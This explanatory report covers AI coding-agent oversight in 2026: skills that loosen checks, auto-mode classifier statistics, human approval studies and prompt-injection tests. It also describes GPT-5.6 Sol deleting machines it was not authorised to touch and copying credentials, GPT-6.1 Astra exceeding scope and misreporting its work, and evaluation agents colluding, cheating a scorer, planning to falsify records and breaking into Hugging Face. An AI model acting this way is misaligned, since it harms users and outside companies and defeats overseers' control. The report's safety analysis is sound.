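Some people remove checks for others as well as for themselves through the skills they share. A skill is a folder of reusable instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description, and developers copy each other's skills freely. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub repositories. They estimate that 88,000 of them, about one in seventeen, contain a line that loosens human oversight. Typical lines tell the agent to proceed without asking the user, keep going until the work is finished, or add a flag that answers "yes" to a program's prompts in advance.

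A line in a skill can cancel a check that exists only in words, such as a user's request to be asked before anything is published, and it can stop other programs from asking for confirmation, but it doesn't turn off the harness's own permission prompts. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, 70.1% of these lines applied unconditionally. Someone who wrote "don't ask" for a disposable test machine may not have considered that another person would load the same line on a production system.

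Sanko and Tian call such a line "a convenience, not an attack", and found no sign that the people who write them mean harm. But the lines are more common where mistakes can do more damage. Among skills with the same amount of language about oversight, those that included shell code had 1.8 times the odds of containing such a line. Copying also spreads the lines, and 2.4% of the groups of near-identical skills that carry them account for half of all the copies.

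However, 16.9% of skills contain a line that tightens oversight, for example by telling the agent to wait for approval before deploying. Both this percentage and the one for loosening are probably too low. The researchers first searched for phrases about oversight, and they roughly estimate that this search found only about a third of the loosening lines. The program that then classified the results caught 61% of the loosening lines in a test, and 70% of the lines it marked were correct. The study also leaves out private skills and those in other languages, and it measures what the files contain, not whether agents obey them.

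### What auto mode looks like to the user

Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a trial for Team plan customers and presented it as a safer alternative to bypass mode for long tasks (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

Suppose the developer with the failing login test uses auto mode. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo those edits in Git. The classifier checks nearly everything else before it runs, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It should allow `npm test`. If the agent tries to empty the production database, the classifier should block the command, because the developer only asked the agent to fix the test.

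By default, auto mode blocks actions that destroy things irreversibly, send private data elsewhere, weaken security or interfere with other people's work. It also blocks the agent from searching for credentials it wasn't given, which the PocketOS agent did before it deleted the company's database. The user's narrow allow-rules still work, but auto mode sets aside very broad ones, such as a rule for all Python programs, so users who relied on those have more of their agent's commands checked than before.

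After the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. It also asks whenever an action matches a rule that the user or employer has written to require a prompt. The classifier is designed never to approve a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to take them has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

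At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic published tests on its own employees' work when it introduced the mode. In 10,000 ordinary actions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that takes 300 actions on a task would run into about one mistaken block, which matters little if it can find another way to proceed.

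The more important test used 52 real overeager actions. The classifier missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

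Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who used bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who manually approved every action with care. It also warned against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with the classifier. Whether most users gain or lose therefore depends on how many review carefully, and the March post gave little evidence on that beyond the approval rate.

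### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

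The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Those six were the only ones people refused among the 116 commands the classifier let through, a rate of about 5%, well below their overall refusal rate. With so few refusals, the difference may be chance, but it doesn't support the hope that people catch what the classifier misses.

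People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed level. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous prompt. Fatigue accounts for only part of the problem, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Showing people fewer prompts might therefore not be enough to make human review work.

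Several features of the study could have made people look worse at reviewing commands than they are. Anthropic commissioned it and sells the product that performed better. The testers weren't protecting their own systems, and a developer whose customers' records are at risk has more reason to read a prompt than someone paid to finish an exercise. Testers may also have thought that refusing a command meant failing the task. It's unclear how much expertise they had, and someone who doesn't know what a command does can't judge whether to refuse it. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the article's chart with a caption that calls them developers.

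The study also didn't report how often either side refused harmless commands. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, but would also have blocked every harmless one. The March figure of 0.4% suggests that the classifier didn't get its results by refusing too much, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different actions.

Human reviewers did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and deleting files. Seven of the actions exceeded the user's request. The published figures imply that people who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of those seven, while an automated model-based reviewer (not Claude Code's)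 stopped about 54%. Both estimates come from comparisons with margins of error of about 12 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance.

Yan's participants had an easier job than a programmer does. They practised on examples, then judged only 18 actions, which were described in plain language instead of shown as shell commands. More than a third of the actions were wrong, and people look harder when they keep finding problems. In ordinary coding, a dangerous command is rare and arrives after dozens of harmless ones. Anthropic's study is more realistic in that respect, but 14% and 60% are so far apart that neither should be treated as the rate at which people catch mistakes.

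A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, stopping about 40% of unrequested actions. For 114 of their 140 rules, they chose to be asked each time, and they then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting rules beforehand often just postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, when approval fatigue could still affect it.

### Real sessions and hostile instructions

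The study with paid testers can't show what happens in real projects, so Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode's rate was lower at every level of severity.

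These sessions involved real work, which makes the result valuable, but they aren't a random sample. They came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have worked on different projects or known the tool better than those who didn't. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded.

How monitoring selects sessions matters even more. Suppose that, out of equal numbers of sessions, monitoring flags 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode. At the reported rates, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would have a lower percentage of harmful sessions among those flagged, but slightly more of them in total. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of harmful sessions per 100,000 of each kind.

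Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against the same models in bypass mode without additional safeguards. Nearly all of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds.

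### What the two catch rates are worth

The earlier rule for when checking an action is worth its cost can be applied to these catch rates. With that rule's invented inputs, an unchecked action costs the company an expected $0.50, and ten seconds of a person's time costs $0.28. A person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands prevents only $0.068 of expected harm per action, which is less than the review costs. A classifier that catches 89% prevents $0.445 per action, so it is worth using if it costs less than that. Anthropic describes the classifier's cost only as a small number of extra tokens.

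At Yan's catch rate of about 60%, human review would prevent about $0.30 in losses per action, just about enough to pay for itself. So the economic case against permission prompts depends on people being as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were.

Adding the same testers to the classifier would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053. That benefit is worth about $0.003 per action, far less than the $0.28 the testers would still cost.

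Human review can still be worth its cost for the few actions that carry most of the risk. Suppose again that 1% of actions carry all of it, so that each has an expected cost of $50 if nothing checks it. The classifier reduces that to about $5.50. A full minute of human review costs $1.67 per action and saves about $2.75 if it catches half of what the classifier missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which fits this calculation.

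Expected harm per action is $0.432 with the inattentive reviewer and $0.055 with the classifier. Replacing that reviewer with the classifier therefore reduces total expected harm unless agents then take about eight times as many actions. An increase that large is plausible, because the product's main attraction is that people can leave it running.

### Why Anthropic made it the default

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The article is marketing, and Anthropic chose the customers who appear in it, but those customers are specific about what they wanted. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, usually has three or four sessions running at once. He started one agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m., through hours when nobody would have been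 awake to answer its permission prompts. It left him three pull requests, which are sets of changes ready for colleagues to review.

Zhou had begun building a similar system before auto mode existed. Nuro's engineers hated answering prompts, but the company thought letting them turn the prompts off was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Nuro then adopted a check that could work while its engineers slept, instead of settling for slower agents. This supports the 2023 prediction that companies with something to lose would not leave agents unchecked.

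Gusto's related worry was that tired engineers were being pushed toward bypass mode. A company can forbid that mode, but engineers can get nearly the same effect by writing broad allow-rules or approving everything. A check that takes no effort is easier to enforce because people have no reason to avoid it.

Anthropic says that among its business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison. Early adopters may already have been the busiest, and more pull requests mean more code for somebody to review. Even so, a manager deciding whether to allow the mode is likely to notice the figure. Anthropic also gains from longer sessions, which make its most capable models more useful and lead customers who pay by use to buy more.

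In August, the company also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra tokens, so it now pays for this safety check itself. That would be surprising if firms simply cut corners on safety. But this check makes the product faster to use, and a firm that pays for it might not pay for one that makes the product slower.

Anthropic's own staff use auto mode by default, which gives the company another reason to want the classifier to work. In one internal session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier stopped the agent. Anthropic would have borne nearly all of the loss. The company published three such successes in August but no list of recent failures, so these cases are better evidence of what agents attempt than of how reliably auto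 mode stops them.

The change reached customers in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Trial release for the Team plan |
| July 10 | Available to all Claude Code users |
| August 14 | Default for new Claude Code sessions on individual paid plans and the Team plan |
| Late October | Planned default for new sessions in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

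In August Anthropic left auto mode optional for large organisations so that their administrators could review the change. That exception has since ended. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default on every plan, including for customers who reach the models through a cloud provider. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and users who have set a different personal default keep it. Organisations that Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start with manual approval.

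Claude Code now has a stricter default when a script runs it unattended than when a person is at the keyboard. It refuses any action that would need approval, unless the script's author has chosen otherwise. This is sensible, since nobody is there to notice if something goes wrong.

Less evidence supports the October extension, which brings automated approval to people who use Claude for everyday work, many of whom don't program. Anthropic notes that the data in its August article apply specifically to Claude Code. These users may not know what a shell command does, but they can often tell whether an email should go to a client. Yan's experiment is closer to the email case and found no clear advantage for the automated reviewer.

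### Cursor and Codex

Cursor made a similar change first with Auto-review, which was its default by late June. Auto-review includes a sandbox, while Claude Code's sandbox is a separate setting that users can combine with auto mode. If the reviewer wrongly approves a command, a sandbox still limits what the command can reach. But for commands that have to contact a cloud provider, the reviewer's judgement matters as much in Cursor as in Claude Code.

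Users of OpenAI's Codex can also choose between modes called Auto-review and Full Access. Trajectory Labs tested both in July with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, as part of the evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review. The evaluation doesn't establish which mode is the default.

Claude looks much safer in these results, but Anthropic lists some reasons for caution. The test left out the protections that both companies build into their own browser extensions, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared. The figures suggest that automated review helps more when the underlying model is easier to fool. It stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas almost no attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without it.

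### Less oversight or better oversight?

Auto mode lets more commands run without human review. Whether this leaves users less protected depends on how they worked before. People who used bypass mode, or had allowed every Python program, now have a check where they had almost none. For people who approved prompts with little scrutiny, the evidence suggests a large improvement, even if real developers are several times as careful as Anthropic's testers. The minority who reviewed prompts carefully are probably less protected, as Anthropic suggested in March, unless they switch back to manual approval for sensitive work.

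Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article do switch back to manual approval. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, verifies each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Zhou switches back before Claude comments on a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. They still check where a mistake would be serious or would affect someone else, which roughly matches the decision rule. But they know the tool well and had to choose to do this, whereas a new user who never opens the settings gets auto mode for everything.

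A person who reads commands can also notice that the agent has misunderstood the job. The classifier isn't meant to catch this, so it will allow a harmless command that wastes an hour. This loss matters because developers intervene more often over misunderstandings than over danger, and the nudge to ask fewer clarifying questions makes it larger. Plans and diffs are better places to catch such errors, and oversight could improve overall if people gave them the attention they no longer give to prompts. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that many would, although no study has yet measured whether they do.

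Relying on one classifier also means that a weakness in it affects every user until Anthropic fixes it, whereas tired developers make different mistakes at different times. A fix also reaches every user, and it takes less time than retraining many developers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples for two weeks and shared some of them. After Anthropic made changes, the classifier missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%.

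Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He would rather work on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. His objection also applies to human review, because a bad command that gets past a person or a classifier can still use the full powers of an administrator's key.

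Companies can combine the two approaches. Vorwerck reports that Gusto gives its agents narrow permissions and sends their requests to outside tools through a separate layer of checks. Vorwerck also reports that Nuro's engineers ban the most dangerous commands outright, so the classifier screens only the rest.

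## OpenAI: one model released despite exceeding instructions, another withheld

Permission prompts, sandboxes and automated reviewers limit an agent that people are already using. A developer can act earlier by withholding a model that exceeds its instructions too often. In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, although its own tests had found that the model exceeded users' intent more often than its predecessor did. In September, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for the same fault.

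### What OpenAI knew about GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI launched on July 9. Сизов (2026) points out in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* that the company had warned about Sol's behaviour two weeks before the launch, in a preview of the system card. The full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) contains the same warning, with the qualification that "absolute rates remain low".

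One of OpenAI's tests measures how well a model avoids accidentally destroying data. The model gets a coding task in a workspace where testers have planted changes that represent a user's own work, and it has to finish the task without overwriting them. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Avoided overwriting the user's work | Avoided it and also did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
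| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (cheaper) | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of attempts, Sol overwrote protected work about 40% more often than GPT-5.5 (17% of attempts versus 12%). Sol still matched GPT-5.5 on the combined score because it did the task correctly slightly more often when it left the user's work alone. The test is meant to be hard, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users lose work.

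OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious. For GPT-5.6, it tried to train the caution into the model instead, so that the model could work more independently. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had the extra instructions when it scored 0.88. If it did, GPT-5.6's lack of them may explain some of the drop.

The other main evidence came from simulating real use. OpenAI cut off coding sessions in which its staff had used GPT-5.5 or an early version of Sol, and had both models continue from the same point. Running the commands would have changed real systems, so another model generated the output of each command, using a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls. To check the realism, OpenAI asked Sol to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Sol mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected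 from guessing.

An automated monitor then graded the severity of each model's continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 is misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Examples include deleting cloud data without asking, switching off monitoring and uploading passwords to an unapproved service. Level 4 requires the action to be part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had never observed Sol doing that.

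Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the simulation, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave a level 3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since changed the scale, so the figure isn't an exact baseline for Sol. But at one turn in 10,000, a developer whose agent takes 50 turns a day would encounter such an action about once in 200 working days, and 10,000 such developers would encounter about 50 a day in total.

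The monitor also misses some cases. In the GPT-5.5 tests, it recognised clear level 3 behaviour 97.6% of the time, based on 21 real transcripts, and borderline behaviour 69% of the time, based on 63.

### Permission for machines 1, 2 and 3

OpenAI published an example from its own staff's use of Sol. A user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), labelled 1, 2 and 3 in the card. Sol looked for them in one namespace, a group within which each name is unique, and didn't find them. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed worktrees, which are working copies of a project's code. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. OpenAI doesn't report that Sol deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 themselves.

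The missing names could have meant that somebody had already deleted the machines or that they were in another namespace. In either case, machines 5, 6 and 7 would have been the wrong targets. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model assumes it may do anything nobody has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. If an agent reads instructions this way, permission to delete three machines would not stop it from deleting others, and users would have to list everything it must leave alone.

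A permission prompt might have worked well here if the command showed the machine numbers, because the user could have compared them with the request. A credential that covered only machines 1, 2 and 3 would have worked without anyone reviewing the command. A sandbox on the user's computer would probably not have helped if the agent was allowed to reach the remote machines.

In another case, Sol was supposed to keep a job running, but the job couldn't read its files. Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine without authorisation. The PocketOS agent had searched for a key in much the same way.

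OpenAI advised people to supervise the agent's work, particularly on long tasks. It also wrote that Sol had significantly accelerated its own development work. Customers want the same speedup, but they get less of it if they have to supervise the agent.

### The deleted files

The first widely read complaint came the day after the launch, when Matt Shumer, who runs the AI start-up OthersideAI, wrote on X that Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The post had 4.5 million views, according to an article collected by the AI Incident Database. On July 13 the developer Bruno Lemos wrote that Sol had deleted his whole production database. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said it had deleted files it shouldn't have touched, though he had backups. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* cautioned that such posts were not statistically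 reliable evidence that the model was to blame.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, confirmed part of the story on July 16. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, he said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automated review, and the model tried to change `HOME` to point to a temporary folder but mistakenly deleted the user's personal folder. `HOME` is a setting that holds the location of that personal folder.

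This is the same problem as a deletion command that relies on an empty folder name. An agent can sensibly point `HOME` at a scratch folder, run tests there and remove the folder afterwards. But if the harness starts a new shell for each command, the change to `HOME` may be lost, and `rm -rf "$HOME"` then deletes the user's documents instead. Sottiaux's statement doesn't explain exactly where the change failed, so this is only one possible explanation. Claude Code checks deletions of the home folder even in bypass mode, whereas Codex evidently had nothing that reliably stopped them.

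The explanation fits Shumer's loss, since he later specified that the model had deleted his home directory, but it doesn't obviously fit Lemos's. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) relates Lemos's account that he asked for a small set of test data to try out his app locally, and that the agent produced it, ran the tests and then began cleaning up data on its own initiative. Deleting a folder on a laptop wouldn't normally empty a production database. Cleaning up the wrong database would, but OpenAI's statement doesn't cover that cause. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier, so he probably lost little data.

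Other reports are harder to judge. Vaughan wrote in *The Agentic Blast Radius* (July 2026) that every reported deletion had happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. In September, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* wrote that the Documents folder on a friend's Mac had emptied the day they installed Codex, although the sandbox and approval requests were on. The session log contained no command that would have done this, so either the log was incomplete or something other than the agent emptied the folder. A March report in the same thread involved GPT-5.4 with full access. If it is accurate, mass deletions in Codex began before Sol.

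### Fixes, and who paid

Sottiaux said the system should not behave this way even when users turn off the safeguards. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, he promised new standing instructions for the model, more guidance toward safer permission modes and extra safeguards in the harness. *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* describes later fixes, which include better automated checks on risky deletions and an instruction not to reuse settings such as `HOME` for temporary files.

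So OpenAI had dropped its extra cautious instructions for this model and then added a new one after users lost files. The check on deletions is the stronger fix, because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. OpenAI also already offered a safer mode before the launch. In April, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) had introduced Codex's Auto-review mode as an alternative to full access, which the paper said removed friction "at the expense of oversight".

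The users bore the immediate losses. OpenAI had to investigate, repair the product and face some bad publicity, but it kept selling Sol. On July 14, a day after Lemos's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Sol's growth was "insane" and that the company was struggling to keep up with demand. Altman had a commercial interest in saying so, and one day is too short to tell whether customers would leave. Even Shumer, after OpenAI staff offered to help him, praised the company for handling the situation "incredibly well".

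### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also objected to how the model reported its work to the user.

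Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the new model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether it did what people wanted. The new model went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done. These faults make each other worse, because a user who gets a false report may not look for the damage until it is too late to undo.

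The model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help, and less prone to what OpenAI calls model laziness, where a model stops before the work is done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist through obstacles. In the virtual-machine case, an agent that stops whenever a name is missing would be tiresome to use, but one that always works around the problem will sometimes pick machine 5.

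Customers encounter agents that do too little far more often than agents that seriously overreach, so their complaints push developers to make agents more persistent. Karnofsky's point about unseen downsides applies to customers, but a developer that monitors millions of sessions can see the rare failures and has less excuse for overlooking them.

OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate what had made the model worse and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. The announcement was about the public release, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's own staff kept using the model.

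Customers could still run other new OpenAI models as agents, and complaints about them continued. In the opening post of a GitHub complaint titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger claimed that GPT-6 Sol had caused more than $10,000 of damage after being told to restart a server. OpenAI has not confirmed the claim, and the user's figure is the only estimate of the damage.

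### Why the two decisions differed

OpenAI's stated reason, worse test results, is the only explanation with direct evidence. Jain named two faults, and admitting them was embarrassing for a company that sells agents. GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at both staying within its limits and reporting honestly, whereas Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in simulated ChatGPT conversations. But OpenAI had also caught Sol fabricating research results in internal use.

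The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra give no scores, and each model was compared with a different predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra may have done much worse than Sol, or OpenAI may have judged similar results more strictly in September than in July. Level 3 rates for both models on the same scale would show which.

Greater capability is a reason to judge an agent more strictly, because an agent that works longer without help takes more actions that nobody sees and can do more damage with each one. But capability alone hadn't stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most powerful model, only weeks earlier. A more capable model is also worth more to customers, so withholding it means giving up more revenue.

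Outside scrutiny grew a great deal between the two decisions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Sol was one of the two models involved, although OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to the other, an unreleased research model. OpenAI later paused some training, and Altman joined calls for slower development in September. A few weeks later, releasing a model known to exceed its authorisation would have been hard to defend. In explaining the decision, OpenAI's spokesperson also mentioned working with Florida and other states on industry-wide rules, so the company was plainly thinking about governments.

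Political attention alone doesn't guarantee restraint, however. OpenAI had already delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to The Indian Express, and released it once the government allowed it. That delay was over concern about people misusing powerful models, while the July break-in drew attention to agents exceeding their limits, the fault OpenAI then found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

The last explanation is that OpenAI had other new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). If Luna is again the cheapest model, customers who cared about price had a new option too. In July, holding back all of GPT-5.6 would have left OpenAI selling models from April or earlier. OpenAI therefore had less to lose by withholding a model in September, but nothing it has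 said shows that this influenced the decision. It also gave up a chance to present its best model at its developer conference the day after the announcement.

These explanations can work together. A company that seeks only profit releases a model if the extra profit exceeds the cost it expects to bear from accidents and criticism. A substitute for the model reduces the extra profit, and scrutiny raises the expected cost.

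| Situation | Extra profit from release | Expected cost to the company | Does release pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, little scrutiny | $500 million | $20 million | Yes |
| No substitute, heavy scrutiny | $500 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Good substitute, little scrutiny | $50 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Good substitute, heavy scrutiny | $50 million | $100 million | No |

The model is equally risky in every row, so a company could release one model and withhold another even if their test results were the same. The causes can't be separated by comparing the two real decisions, because nearly everything changed between July and September.

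The best-supported explanation is that the test results gave OpenAI its reason to withhold the model, and the July break-in probably made it less willing to accept such results. OpenAI had released Sol despite knowing that it exceeded instructions, and Sol's accidents mainly affected users who had turned the safeguards off. The September decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up sales of a finished product over this kind of fault. It would be stronger evidence of a lasting incentive if OpenAI had published in advance the rate of level 3 actions at which it would refuse to release a model, since a company can relax an unpublished limit when a rival launches something better.

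## Hugging Face: agents under test break into an outside company

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Unlike the people who lost files to GPT-5.6 Sol, Hugging Face had not chosen to run the agents involved. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible.

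### A test of hacking ability

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each agent gets software with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI runs such tests before a release to decide what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company turned off some of the safeguards its customers get, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. To contain the agents, it relied on a sandbox with no direct internet access.

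Nobody reviewed the agents' commands before they ran, and there were far too many agents for that to be practical. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

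No person told the agents to break into Hugging Face. They were trying to pass the test, which has 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of those, some of which may be impossible, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent, and many agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

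OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they believed the program would reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

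A clearer instruction might not have prevented this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that wrote in its reasoning during the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." Another agent paused over a similar concern, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The behaviour resembles the overeager actions in earlier cases, but the agents also researched how to falsify the records of their work so that the scoring program wouldn't detect the cheating. It is harder to describe that research as excessive helpfulness.

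### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers Hugging Face uses to process datasets and took full control of at least one. They gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected passwords and keys, including some for the company's internal messaging. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's own code, but nobody merged it.

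The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Agents copied some private data to public pages on the site, some of it encrypted. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download. An attacker who wanted to do damage could have done much more with the same access.

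Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced keys and brought in outside forensic specialists. The company also advised users to replace their access keys. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. It instead ran an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers.

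The agents also used leaked credentials to get into four accounts at four other services, as eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports. OpenAI said none of these intrusions was as serious as the one at Hugging Face.

### When the attack began

Published start dates range from July 7 to July 11 because they refer to different events. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers actions from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. But the reconstruction is based on logs on a separate code sandbox, so the earliest actions may have been preparations elsewhere.

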